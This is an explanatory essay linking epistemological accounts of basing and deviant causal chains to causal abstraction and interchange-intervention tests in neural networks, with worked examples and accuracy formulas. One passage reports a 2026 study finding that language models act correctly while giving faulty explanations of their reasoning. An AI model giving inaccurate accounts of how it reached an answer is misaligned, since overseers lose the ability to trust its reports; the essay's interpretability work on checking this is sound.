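# Causal abstraction and interchange interventions as a test for non-deviant reasoning in neural networks

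## Believing for a reason, deviant causes, and causal models of networks

Causal abstraction is a relation between a detailed causal description of a system and a simpler one that leaves out most of the detail. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies what neural networks compute internally, use it to decide when a short algorithm faithfully describes a network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) propose it as the theoretical foundation for the field in *Causal Abstraction*. The usual test is the interchange intervention, in which an experimenter runs the network on one input, swaps in some internal values from its run on a different input, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

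Good evidence can cause a person's belief without being the reason they hold it, if it causes the belief in the wrong way. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justification, call this a deviant causal chain. An experiment that shows a neural network runs a sound reasoning algorithm may or may not also show that its answers are free of this fault. Finding out requires some terms from both epistemology and neural network research.

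### Having reasons and using them

Turri's *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification* describes two jurors at the trial of Mr Mansour, who is guilty. Both have followed the evidence closely and come to believe that he did it. Miss Knowit believes it because of the evidence, while Miss Not believes it because he looks suspicious. Both have the same good reasons available, and their belief is true, but only Miss Knowit knows that Mansour is guilty.

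A proposition has *propositional justification* for a person who has good reasons to believe it, even if she believes it for other reasons or doesn't believe it at all. A belief has *doxastic justification* when the person holds it on an appropriate basis. *The Basing Relation and the Impossibility of the Debasing Demon* (Bondy and Carter) treats roughly these definitions as platitudes. *The Intertwinement of Propositional and Doxastic Justification* (Melis 2018) adds that the first is a property of propositions and the second a property of beliefs. So "Mansour is guilty" has propositional justification for both jurors, but only Miss Knowit's belief has doxastic justification.

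*Basing* is the relation between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it. On the common view, propositional justification plus basing gives doxastic justification, and basing is exactly what Miss Not lacks. Silva, in *Does Doxastic Justification Have a Basing Requirement?*, challenges the idea that a justified belief needs a basis in this sense. Turri objects instead that adding basing to propositional justification is not enough.

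In Turri's best example, Mr Ponens and Mr Lacy both know that the Spurs will win if they play the Pistons, and that the Spurs will play the Pistons. From these premises alone, each man concludes that the Spurs will win. Ponens uses modus ponens (from "if p then q" and "p", infer "q"). Lacy uses a rule that Turri calls modus profusus, which permits any conclusion from a pair of premises. Lacy's belief is unjustified even though he bases the right conclusion on good reasons. Turri stipulates that the premises cause both beliefs non-deviantly, so the problem is Lacy's rule rather than a deviant causal chain. To tell Ponens from Lacy, an experiment would have to reveal more than which evidence an answer depends on. Recovering the rule might be enough, and that is a large part of the appeal of looking for algorithms inside a network.

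### Why causing a belief is not enough

It is natural to suppose that basing a belief on a reason is just a matter of the reason causing the belief. If Miss Knowit believes something on the basis of the evidence, then the evidence is why she believes it. Bondy and Carter describe two simple versions of this idea. In the first, a belief is based on the reasons that causally sustain it. In the second, the historical version, it is based on the reasons in its causal history. The historical version seems to better fit a network that computes an answer in a single pass, since nothing has to sustain the answer afterwards.

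Alvin Plantinga gave the standard counterexample in 1993. A man suddenly sees Silvia and comes to believe that he sees her. The belief rattles him, and he drops his cup of hot tea, which scalds his leg. He then comes to believe that his leg hurts. His belief about Silvia is one of the causes of this second belief, but it is not his evidence for it. He believes that his leg hurts because he can feel the pain.

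Each belief is fine on its own, since the man does see Silvia and his leg does hurt. The first belief causes the second, but it is not his reason for holding it. If he had not seen her, he would have kept hold of the cup and would not believe that his leg hurts. An experimenter who could switch the sighting on and off would see the belief about his leg come and go with it, but would learn nothing about the man's evidence for that belief.

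The example is too easy in one respect, because seeing Silvia is no evidence that one's leg hurts. A checker could dismiss the connection by asking whether the cause supports the belief. That check would not work on a variation of Turri's jurors. Suppose the fingerprint testimony upsets Miss Not, Mansour's face begins to look sinister to her because she is upset, and she finds him guilty on the basis of his face. Good evidence of guilt has caused her belief in his guilt, and she would not have formed the belief without the testimony, but she still does not hold it on the basis of the fingerprints. This is the pattern to worry about in a network, where the answer may well be the one that the evidence supports.

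Emotion is one of several things that can make a causal chain deviant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* also lists glitches in the brain, wandering thoughts and wishful thinking. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, describes the general fault as reasons causing beliefs in ways that are too strange or too indirect. A causal theorist can reply that basing is *non-deviant* causation, but this is uninformative until someone explains what "non-deviant" means. Bondy and Carter compare the reply to defining knowledge as "non-accidentally true belief", which is correct as a guide to theorising but explains almost nothing. Several philosophers have proposed explanations, and any test for deviance has to rely on some account of this kind.

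Philosophers also dispute whether basing requires causation. In Keith Lehrer's 1971 case, a superstitious lawyer believes that his client is innocent because the tarot cards indicate it. He then finds a complicated argument that establishes the client's innocence, and he recognises that it does. But only his faith in the cards is strong enough to sustain the belief against the general conviction that the client is guilty. Lehrer thought that the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Alvin Goldman found this unconvincing, and his intuition seems the better one, since a man who believes something solely because of the cards has not used his argument. Causal tests do not depend on settling this dispute. Lehrer himself recognised, as Turri notes, that his case leaves open whether certain kinds of causation are *sufficient* for basing.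 If Lehrer is right about the lawyer, a network could fail a causal test, but the failure would not prove that basing is absent.

### Activations, layers and directions

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. Each of its layers computes a new list from the output of earlier layers, using weights set by training. The numbers computed for a particular input are the network's *activations*, and a single position in a list is a neuron. Activations change from one input to the next, while the weights stay the same. In an interchange intervention, experimenters swap activations.

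Most current language models, ChatGPT and Claude among them, are transformers. A transformer breaks text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a list of numbers, a vector, for each token. This running total is the *residual stream*, and every layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step, leaving out a rescaling operation, as

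$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention term, $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell$, is added. The attention term mostly moves information from one token's vector to another's. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) term transforms each token's vector separately.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that layers add to the residual stream rather than overwrite it, so a layer's contribution stays there until another layer removes it. Information can therefore pass from an early layer to a late one without going through the computations in between. Anyone trying to show that evidence reached the answer by one particular route has to account for this possibility.

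Single neurons are poor units for such work because many of them respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. The residual stream, which has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, has no privileged axes, since rotating it along with all the matrices that interact with it would not change the model's behavior. Researchers therefore look for *directions*. A direction $\phi$ is a fixed weighting of the activations $h$, and the projection $\phi^\top h$ is a single number that measures how far $h$ points that way. The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces its current form to a 2022 paper by Elhage and others.

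Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, recount the best-known example. Researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that became active for pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and for descriptions of it in various languages. When they forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature therefore has a causal effect in the network and does not merely correlate with the topic. However, Barez and colleagues regard the linear hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they warn that a direction that steers a behaviour may not be the network's only encoding of the relevant concept.

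### Networks and algorithms as causal models

Comparing a network with an algorithm requires writing both in the same form. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines a *causal model* as a pair $\mathcal{M} = (\mathbf{V}, \mathcal{F})$. $\mathbf{V}$ is a set of variables, each with its possible values. $\mathcal{F}$ contains a *mechanism* for every variable, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of its parents, the variables it directly depends on. If the dependencies contain no cycles, one can set the inputs and compute forward to the output.

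An *intervention* changes a mechanism. The simplest kind, a hard intervention, replaces a variable's function with a constant, so that the variable takes a chosen value regardless of its parents' values. The variables downstream are then computed using the new value.

Their example is an algorithm for a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, either both matching or both mismatched. In the causal model, the inputs $A_1, A_2, A_3, A_4$ are each 0 or 1. The variable $B_1$ is 1 if $A_1 = A_2$ and otherwise 0, and $B_2$ is defined the same way for $A_3$ and $A_4$. The output $C$ is 1 if $B_1 = B_2$ and otherwise 0. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the left pair matches and the right pair does not, so $B_1 = 1$, $B_2 = 0$ and $C = 0$. If we intervene to set $B_2$ to 1, the output becomes 1, although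 the inputs on the right still differ.

A neural network already fits the definition. Each neuron is a variable, and its mechanism is the weighted sum of its inputs together with whatever function the network applies to that sum. Geiger and colleagues write out a small network by hand for the same task. Its first hidden layer has four neurons, which compute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3),$$

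where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. Write $d_1 = |x_1 - x_2|$ and $d_2 = |x_3 - x_4|$ for the gaps within the pairs. The remaining layers then compute

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(|d_1 - d_2| - 0.99\,(d_1 + d_2)\big),$$

and a value of zero counts as the answer "alike". With inputs of 0 and 1, $y$ is zero when the gaps are equal and 0.01 when they are not.

On (1, 1, 0, 1) the hidden neurons take the values 0, 0, 0, 1, and $y$ is 0.01, which agrees with the algorithm's $C = 0$. Setting $B_2$ to 1 in the algorithm corresponds to setting both neurons for the right-hand pair to 0 in the network. This lowers $y$ to 0, so the network's answer flips, just as the algorithm's did. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if matching interventions on the two always have matching effects.

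Training rarely produces such a tidy structure. When researchers trained a network on this task, they could find no groups of neurons that corresponded to $B_1$ and $B_2$. They found a match only after rotating the activation space, which amounts to looking at directions. The search was possible because an experimenter can read and set every variable in a network exactly. Geiger and colleagues stress that nobody can do this to a brain or an economy.

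### The question to put to a network

Suppose a language model reads the transcript of Mansour's trial and outputs "guilty". The *high-level model* is a small causal model of how the language model is supposed to have reasoned. An *evidence variable* is a variable in the high-level model that represents what the evidence in the input establishes, for instance that the fingerprints on the weapon are Mansour's. If the network's activations implement the high-level model, did the evidence cause the answer in the right way?

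If deleting the fingerprint testimony from the transcript changes the answer, we still do not know whether the testimony was the model's reason for answering "guilty". The deletion only switches off the first cause in the chain, which corresponds to the sighting of Silvia. The testimony might push the model towards "guilty" only because it makes the transcript read like a detective story, in which the accused usually did it. The model would then be much like the juror who takes against Mansour's face. Intervening on activations is more promising because it acts partway along the chain. It can test whether the answer depends on the network's internal representation of whose fingerprints they are, while the wording of the transcript stays fixed.

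This does not require deciding first whether networks have beliefs. We can replace the epistemologists' "belief" with "answer" and "reason" with "evidence in the input", and still distinguish evidence that merely causes an answer from evidence that causes it in the right way. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies the basing relation to the outputs of language models and argues that they systematically lack it, because models act correctly while giving faulty explanations, and diagnose problems correctly but fail to fix them. These mismatches are good evidence against trusting the explanations, but weaker evidence about basing, because a model could reach its answer from the right evidence by sound reasoning and then describe that reasoning badly.

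The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed a more ambitious programme, reported in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025), of interpreting AI systems through propositional attitudes. Researchers would look for the propositions that describe a system's goals and its models of the world, though Chalmers concedes that no broad and reliable techniques for this exist yet. Asking whether a network bases its answer on a reason requires only an input, an output and the activations between them. But this narrower question leaves out any part of basing that depends on the believer's own view of the evidence, so even a positive answer would leave open whether the network believes anything.

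## Stating what the right way requires before testing

Most philosophers who write about basing accept what Schönherr calls Basing Causalism, the view that a person bases a belief on a reason only if the reason is part of the belief's causal history. Turri's *Believing For a Reason* defends this view with the example of Butch, a butcher who can judge the weight of a slab of meat by eye as reliably as a scale can. Butch looks at a slab on a scale, so he has two good reasons to believe that it weighs 25 pounds, the slab's appearance and the scale's reading, but he forms the belief for only one of them. Turri thinks that only causation can explain which one, because a reason that made no difference to a belief was not the reason for it.

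Causal theorists disagree about which kind of causation is enough for non-deviant reasoning. An experimenter has to choose an answer before running a test, since otherwise almost any result could be taken as evidence of the right kind.

### Causes with nothing in between

McCain (2011), in *The interventionist account of causation and the basing relation*, defines the right kind of causing in terms of interventions. He uses the philosopher James Woodward's notion of an intervention, which must affect the outcome only through the variable it sets. Relative to a chosen set of variables, X is a *direct cause* of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while we hold every other variable in the set fixed at some value. X is an *actual cause* of Y if, roughly, changing X from its actual value would have changed Y, once we allow for backup causes.

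Something can be an actual cause without being a direct cause, or the reverse. Suppose an arsonist's device fails, but a short circuit produces a spark and the room burns. The short circuit is an actual cause of the fire but not a direct one, because it makes no difference once we fix whether there is a spark. The device is a direct cause because it would have made a difference if there had been no spark, but it is not an actual cause because there was one.

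McCain holds that a person bases her belief on her reasons, in the way that justified belief requires, if each reason is both a direct and an actual cause of the belief, and the reasons together are strong enough to sustain it when all its other direct causes are set to zero. Suppose Sally has good reasons for a belief and also badly wants it to be true, and either would have been enough to convince her. On McCain's account, she believes for her reasons. A simple before-and-after comparison would suggest that the reasons did nothing, because she would still hold the belief without them.

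McCain rules out deviant cases by requiring that reasons cause the belief directly. This rules out the Silvia case, since seeing her makes no difference to the man's belief about his leg once we hold the scald fixed. It also rules out a purely mental detour. If Sally's reasons make her think about how much she likes butterflies, and this thought makes her believe the conclusion, then that thought is the direct cause and she has not based her belief on her reasons. The drawback is that in a long chain of inferences, only the last premises are direct causes of the conclusion. McCain accepts this, but says the earlier premises still matter because the later ones have to be justified by them.

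Some causes are direct but still seem to be of the wrong kind. Turri describes Wilt, who believes that the lettuce has wilted. Because a group of his neurons malfunctions, this belief causes him to believe that the Patriots will win twelve games this season, with no other mental state in between. Jewell (2015), in *Believing for Reasons*, gives a similar case in which, because of a brain lesion, Margo's belief that her coffee is bitter directly causes her to believe that the actor Vincent Gallo loves shellfish. It seems plain that the bitterness of her coffee is not her reason for believing this about Gallo.

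McCain also discusses a deviant neural pathway, but in his case the reasons at the start of the pathway support the belief at the end. He counts this as basing because he thinks what matters is how the mental states are related, however oddly the underlying neurons behave. Jewell takes him to count cases like Margo's as basing too, a verdict that is hard to accept. But McCain's own case is closer to what we would worry about in a network, where good evidence leads by a strange route to the answer it supports. His verdict on that case is at least arguable.

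### Habits of thought

Wilt's belief looks like an accident, so perhaps a belief must be caused in a way that is typical of the believer. David Armstrong proposed a theory of this kind in 1973. As Jewell presents it, one belief must sustain the other and, in doing so, realise a general disposition: whenever the person believes that something is F, that belief creates (if necessary) and sustains the belief that the same thing is G. On Turri's looser condition, a reason is among your reasons for a belief if its causing the belief manifests at least some of your cognitive traits. These traits include any disposition or habit of forming or sustaining beliefs in certain circumstances, such as trusting testimony.

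Jewell's counterexample to Armstrong is Ann, whose malfunctioning mind compels her to believe that a person is her friend for as long as she believes something bad about that person. She deplores the compulsion but cannot stop it. When she comes to believe that her boss Prabha is rude, she also starts to believe that Prabha is her friend. The pattern is perfectly general, but Jewell thinks that Ann believes in the friendship for no reason at all. Armstrong's defenders could reply that she has a terrible reason. Jewell concedes that the example can be read that way, but says he means the malfunction to act more like a blow to the head.

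Ye, in *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*, gives a better counterexample to Turri. Joe always runs when he believes that he is late for class, and when he runs he believes that he is running. He therefore has a settled habit of believing that he is running whenever he believes that he is late, but his lateness is not his reason for believing that he is running. Turri could reply that a habit that passes through Joe's legs is not a *cognitive* trait. Ye answers that ordinary inference also passes through physical events in the brain. This overlooks that neurons carry out thinking in a way that legs do not, but Joe's habit still fits Turri's definition as stated. Jewell considers tightening the definition to count only dispositions that normally yield knowledge, but then nobody could believe anything for a bad reason, which people often do.

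Appeals to disposition have a further difficulty, which Blake-Turner illustrates in *Acting and believing on the basis of reasons* with an example of Ernest Sosa's. A fragile vase falls, and a demon who hates to see fragile things hit the floor zaps it at the moment of impact. The vase shatters, as fragile vases do, but its shattering merely *accords* with its fragility and does not manifest it. To tell manifesting a disposition from merely according with it, we may already need to know which causes are deviant. Blake-Turner replies that the distinction applies to vases as well as to believers, so we could understand it without first having a theory of basing. That may be right, but it offers little help in deciding which of the two a particular case is.

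### Causing a belief by supporting it

Joe and Ann form beliefs by rules that ignore whether one belief supports the other. Wedgwood (2006), in *The normative force of reasoning*, treats reasoning as a causal process that depends on such support. As Jewell reports his view, the premises must directly cause the belief *in virtue of* rationalising it (making it rational to hold). The person needs a general disposition to form beliefs, across a suitable range of propositions, in response to states that rationalise those beliefs.

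Moore (2023), in *Can the Epistemic Basing Relation be a Brain Process?*, adopts this idea and applies it to the Silvia case, where the sighting has its effect by being upsetting. The idea works equally well for the harder variation on Turri's jurors, in which the fingerprint testimony supports Miss Not's verdict but leads her to it only because it upsets her. It comes closer to explaining what is wrong with her reasoning than an appeal to directness or habit does.

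Wedgwood's condition covers only good reasoning. Someone who believes she will win the lottery because she dreamed it has a reason for her belief, though the dream does not rationalise it. This limit does not much trouble Wedgwood, who set out to explain justified reasoning, and it need not trouble an experimenter who wants to know whether a network reasons soundly.

### Taking the reason to support the belief

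Doxastic accounts hold that what a belief is based on depends on the believer's own view of the evidence. In the purest versions, if someone believes something and also believes that a certain reason is good evidence for it, she thereby holds the belief on the basis of that reason, whether or not the reason caused the belief.

The main case for leaving causation out is Lehrer's superstitious lawyer, who sees that a complicated argument proves his client innocent of a murder but whose belief depends on tarot cards. All the evidence indicates that the client committed seven other murders, and everyone assumes that he committed this one too. The crimes are so horrible that the argument alone could never have overcome the lawyer's desire to believe that the killer of all eight victims has been found. If he now *knows* that his client is innocent of the eighth murder, it must be because of the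 argument, since card-reading doesn't give anyone knowledge. So a doxastic theorist says that he bases his belief on the argument, while a causal theorist has to say that he bases it on the cards.

Robert Audi denies that the lawyer's belief is justified, because the lawyer would have believed his client innocent even if the man had been guilty, provided that the cards came out the same way (reported in Korcz 1997, *Recent Work On The Basing Relation*). Korcz replies that we can make the cards reliable and let the lawyer know that they are. Audi's objection then no longer applies, and Korcz thinks that the lawyer's belief still rests partly on the argument. But this change also weakens the example, because a lawyer with reliable cards already knows from them that his client is innocent, and we no longer need the argument to explain how he knows.

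Jewell raises a different doubt, which is whether the argument is really idle. Suppose Johanna is holding up a piano, and Margot helps only while Johanna keeps holding it. The piano would stay up if Margot let go but fall if Johanna did, yet both are holding it up. In the same way, the lawyer's argument could help sustain his belief even though it would fail to do so without the cards. For the case to challenge causal theorists, Lehrer has to stipulate that the argument contributes nothing, and it is then much less tempting to say that the lawyer knows. Turri shares this intuition but admits that he has found no plausible way to argue for it without begging the question.

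Turri has a stronger argument against doxastic accounts. In his example, Martin judges that water under the surface of Mars is good evidence of life elsewhere in the universe. He is also certain that the conditions for life are abundant, and judges that this is good evidence too. But months on the academic job market have exhausted him, and he bases his belief in extraterrestrial life only on the abundance of these conditions. A doxastic theorist has to call this impossible. She might suggest that Martin has forgotten or rejected his judgement about the water, but Turri compares him to a jaded politician who still believes that he ought to help the poor and no longer feels moved to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another example, in which Ezekiel believes whatever his cult leader tells him, including that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes.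 Accepting this does not make all his other beliefs rest on his belief in God.

Ye's theory combines the two approaches. Someone bases the belief that p on a reason R if and only if R causes the belief, and does so *because* she believes that R supports p. Ye explains this "because" with Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes. When pressing a key moves a computer's cursor, the key press is the triggering cause. The engineers who built the computer are the structuring cause, since they set it up so that the press has this effect. Likewise, R triggers the belief that p, and the person's belief that R supports p sets her up to respond to R by believing p. Joe doesn't believe that being late supports the claim that he is running, so Ye's theory correctly implies that he doesn't base his belief that he is running on his being late.

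Ye also explains bad basing, which occurs when the belief that the reasons support the conclusion is itself unjustified. For example, a detective might rely on fingerprints and witnesses only because he read in his tea leaves that this evidence points to the suspect. Turri's Mr Lacy, who thinks that any conclusion follows from any two premises, makes much the same mistake.

Requiring a belief about support raises two familiar objections. The first is that this belief may need a further belief to support it, which starts a regress. Ye replies that the regress stops at basic rules such as modus ponens, which we can justifiably believe without basing them on anything. The second is that small children seem to believe things for reasons without having any theory of evidence. Ye replies that a thought as simple as "if R then p" is enough, and that it need not be explicit.

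### When the wiring is at fault

Jewell argues that one sort of case defeats all these causal theories. A degenerative disease has destroyed Carlos's disposition to reason by modus ponens but left the rest of his reasoning intact. By luck, he then develops a brain lesion that makes his beliefs conform to modus ponens again. He believes that today is Memorial Day and that if it is Memorial Day, it is a holiday, and the lesion causes him to believe that it is a holiday. The cause is direct, the pattern is general, and the premises rationalise the conclusion, but Jewell's intuition is that Carlos still does not believe the conclusion for a reason.

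Wedgwood anticipated something like this, saying that a very specific disposition might be a mere compulsion, implanted by "a manipulative neuroscientist", and that real reasoning must exercise a fairly general ability. Jewell agrees about abilities but points out that Wedgwood framed his theory in terms of dispositions. Carlos has the general disposition to respond to rationalising states, although one part of it happens to run through a lesion.

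Jewell argues that adding a belief about support does not help. He imagines John, whose lesion acts only when he believes both that someone is rude and that rudeness makes friendship likely. Together, the two beliefs then produce the belief that the person is his friend. Ye could answer that what makes brain activity a glitch is that it does not result from the person's view of the evidence. John may well pass by that standard, but Jewell disputes that he should.

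Jewell proposes that believing for a reason is the successful exercise of a *capacity* to sustain one belief with another. The capacity's function is to make beliefs sensitive to good reasons, so that a person gives up a belief when she lacks sufficient reason for it. A capacity has an aim, which a mere disposition may lack. A damaged knife may be disposed to snap when it chops carrots, but it has no capacity to snap. A heart might also circulate blood through some lucky breakdown without exercising its capacity to pump, and Carlos's lesion is like that breakdown.

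One might object that explaining believing for reasons by a capacity to believe for reasons is uninformative, like Molière's medical student saying that opium causes sleep because it has the power to cause sleep. Jewell answers that naming the capacity's function makes the account informative. But he grants that one can always ask what makes a particular instance of causation an exercise of the capacity.

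In a case put to Jewell, Ade has a capacity with the right function, but it works through anxiety. One belief makes him extremely anxious, and the anxiety sustains another belief. Jewell says that Ade believes for reasons, in an unusual way. He also allows that people with severe brain damage might receive an artificial capacity to believe for reasons. If so, a surgeon's implant and Carlos's lesion could do exactly the same thing, yet only the implant would let its owner believe for reasons. The difference would lie in what each is for, and even the closest observation of the two men's thinking would not reveal it.

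### Predictions about a network

In the earlier example, a language model reads the transcript of Mansour's trial and outputs "guilty". Let the evidence variable $E$ record whose fingerprints are on the weapon. An experimenter can change $E$ inside the network by copying in activations from a run on another transcript.

If McCain is right, changing $E$ while holding everything else in the high-level model fixed should change the answer. He mostly treats variables as on or off but allows finer values, which make a much better test for a network. If the model uses the testimony as evidence, its answer should depend on whether the fingerprints are Mansour's or his neighbour's, and a doubtful match should affect it less than a clear one. Whose fingerprints they are shouldn't matter if the testimony affects the answer only by making the transcript read like a detective story. The experimenter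 can also fix the detective-story variable and check that $E$ still has an effect. However, whether that effect counts as direct depends on the set of variables. McCain's set consists mainly of mental states, but there is no agreed list of those for a network, so the experimenter can hold fixed only the intermediate variables she has thought to include.

She should be careful with null results too. If the transcript also contains a confession, changing $E$ may have no effect, just as Sally would have kept her belief without her reasons. In that case, she should remove the confession and change $E$ again.

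Wedgwood's idea leads to a more demanding experiment, which tests whether the effect of $E$ depends on how much the fingerprints prove, given the rest of the transcript. Suppose the weapon is a bread knife from Mansour's own kitchen. His prints on it prove very little, so setting $E$ to "Mansour's" should move the answer much less than if the knife were the victim's. A model that responded just as strongly in both cases would be reacting to a cue. Blake-Turner likewise suggests that treating something as a reason includes a tendency to drop the belief it supports when new evidence undercuts that support.

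On Armstrong's and Turri's accounts, the same pattern should hold for other defendants and other crimes, including cases not used to find where the network represents $E$. Experimenters can test this by running swaps on any number of new cases. But success shows only that the network's behaviour accords with a disposition, which was also true of the vase's behaviour.

Doxastic accounts require some state, call it $T$, that registers that the fingerprints support guilt. Ye adds that this state should control whether the evidence has any effect. Write $Y(e,t)$ for the answer when the experimenter sets $E$ to $e$ and $T$ to $t$, with 1 standing for "Mansour's" and for "supports guilt", and 0 for their absence. In a case with no other evidence of guilt, Ye's theory implies

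$$Y(1,1) \neq Y(0,1) \quad\text{but}\quad Y(1,0) = Y(0,0).$$

The fingerprints affect the answer only when $T$ is on. Swapping both states at once could test this, but a deviant route can produce the same pattern. Ye describes someone who thinks that the room is hot and that this supports the conclusion that she is perspiring. Together the two thoughts excite her, the excitement makes her perspire, and she notices that she is perspiring. If neither thought alone would have excited her, she satisfies the formula without basing her belief that she is perspiring on the heat.

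There may also be no $T$ to find. Training, which sets the weights, is the closest thing in a network to Ye's engineers. A network could get from fingerprints to "guilty" by a rule built into its weights, without any activation representing that the fingerprints support the verdict. Swapping activations would not change that rule. On Ye's theory, such a network would not base its answer on the evidence. Philosophers who think a disposition can amount to taking something as support would disagree.

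Jewell's account is the hardest to test, because a swap can show what part of a network does but not what it is for. Training on correct answers rewards them however the network arrives at them, so it would favour a lucky shortcut as much as responding to evidence. This weakens the argument that such training gives parts of the network the function of responding to evidence.

| Account | Prediction about the network | Could swapping activations test it? |
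|---|---|---|
| McCain: direct and actual causation | The answer varies with $E$ over a range of values, with no stray intermediate | Yes, but only relative to the variables someone has listed |
| Armstrong and Turri: disposition or cognitive trait | The same pattern holds in new cases | Partly; swaps show accordance with a disposition, which may not be manifestation |
| Wedgwood: causation in virtue of rationalising | The effect of $E$ depends on what the evidence supports in context | Yes, by making the same swap where the evidence is strong and where it is undercut |
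| Doxastic accounts: taking the reason to support the belief | Some state registers that the evidence supports the answer | Partly; a swap shows whether the state has effects, which these accounts do not require |
| Ye: causation because of a belief about support | That state controls whether $E$ affects the answer | Yes, with a double swap, though some deviant routes would also pass |
| Jewell: exercise of a capacity | The route from $E$ to the answer has the function of tracking good reasons | No; swaps can test sensitivity to reasons but not function |

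## Writing the hypothesis and running interchange interventions

Before swapping anything, an experimenter has to write a high-level model that fixes the right output for every swap. A case smaller than Mansour's trial shows how this works. A network receives three facts about a suspect and outputs whether he was at the scene. Let $W$ be 1 if a witness reports that he was there, $R$ be 1 if the witness is reliable, and $F$ be 1 if camera footage shows him there. The hypothesis is that the network computes

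$$J = W \wedge R, \qquad Y = J \vee F,$$

where $\wedge$ means "and", $\vee$ means "or", and the answer $Y$ is "yes" when it equals 1. $J$ is an evidence variable, since it represents what the testimony establishes. A report from an unreliable witness establishes nothing, so $J$ is then 0. The model therefore respects Wedgwood's idea that a report should move the answer only when it supports that answer.

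Other algorithms give the same answers. One computes $W \vee F$ and $R \vee F$, and outputs "yes" if both are 1. It never computes what the testimony establishes, but it agrees with the hypothesis on all eight possible inputs, so the network's ordinary answers cannot distinguish the two algorithms.

### Two swaps on paper

The experimenter gets her predictions by first performing each interchange intervention on the high-level model. In one example, the base input is a report from an unreliable witness with no footage, $(W, R, F) = (1, 0, 0)$, so $J$ is 0 and the answer is "no". The source input is the same report from a reliable witness, $(1, 1, 0)$, so $J$ is 1. She keeps the base's inputs, replaces $J$ with the source's value and recomputes the answer, getting $1 \vee 0 = 1$. If the hypothesis is right, the network should output "yes" after the corresponding swap. No ordinary input could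 put the model in this state, because $J$ is 1 while the witness is still unreliable. The swap therefore tests whether the answer depends on $J$ itself or on the facts from which the network normally computes $J$.

A more revealing swap uses two inputs whose answers are both "yes". In the base, $(1, 1, 0)$, a reliable witness places the suspect at the scene and there is no footage. In the source, $(0, 1, 1)$, the witness does not report seeing him but the camera shows him. Copying $J = 0$ from the source into the base should change the answer to "no", because the base then has neither good testimony nor footage. An experimenter who mistook the network's final answer for $J$ would copy one "yes" over another and see no change. The rival algorithm cannot produce "no" here either, because $W \vee F$ and $R \vee F$ are both 1 on both inputs.

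The eight inputs make 64 ordered pairs of base and source, counting each input's pairing with itself. After a swap on $J$, the answer should be "yes" if the source has $J = 1$ or the base has $F = 1$. A perfect result looks like this:

| Base input | $J$ in the source | Number of pairs | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footage | 0 or 1 | 32 | yes | yes |
| No footage, $J = 0$ | 0 | 18 | no | no |
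| No footage, $J = 0$ | 1 | 6 | no | yes |
| No footage, $J = 1$ | 1 | 2 | yes | yes |
| No footage, $J = 1$ | 0 | 6 | yes | no |

Only 12 of the 64 swaps should change the answer. Swapping a part of the network with no influence on the output would still give the right result for the other 52, so a score below 100% should be compared with a baseline of 81%.

### The same swaps inside a network

To repeat this in a network, the experimenter chooses a *site*, which in a transformer is usually one layer's activations at one token, and an alignment map, which specifies the part of those activations that corresponds to $J$. The simplest choice is whole-state patching, which copies everything at the site. She then picks pairs of inputs. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, keep only inputs that the network gets right, so that a failed swap is evidence against the hypothesis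 rather than a sign that the network can't do the task.

Geiger and colleagues, in *Causal Abstraction*, define the interchange intervention for any causal model $\mathcal{M}$. With a single source $s$ and a set of target variables $\mathbf{X}$, it is

$$\mathrm{IntInv}(\mathcal{M}, s, \mathbf{X}) = \mathrm{Proj}_{\mathbf{X}}\big(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{M}_s)\big).$$

$\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{M}_s)$ is the list of values that all the variables take when the model runs on $s$, and $\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathbf{X}}$ keeps only the values of $\mathbf{X}$. The experimenter then runs the model on the base input with $\mathbf{X}$ held at these values. The same definition applies to the high-level model $\mathcal{H}$ and to the network, which is the low-level model $\mathcal{L}$.

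Write $\mathcal{H}_{J \leftarrow s}(b)$ for the high-level model's output on the base $b$ after she copies in $J$ from $s$. Write $\mathcal{L}_{\Pi_J \leftarrow s}(b)$ for the network's output after she copies in $\Pi_J$, the part of the activations aligned with $J$. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps on which the two outputs agree:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \mathbb{E}_{(b,s) \sim P}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\Pi_J \leftarrow s}(b) = \mathcal{H}_{J \leftarrow s}(b)\big]\Big].$$

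The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and $P$ is the distribution from which she draws her pairs. If she paired each input only with itself, IIA would equal the network's ordinary accuracy.

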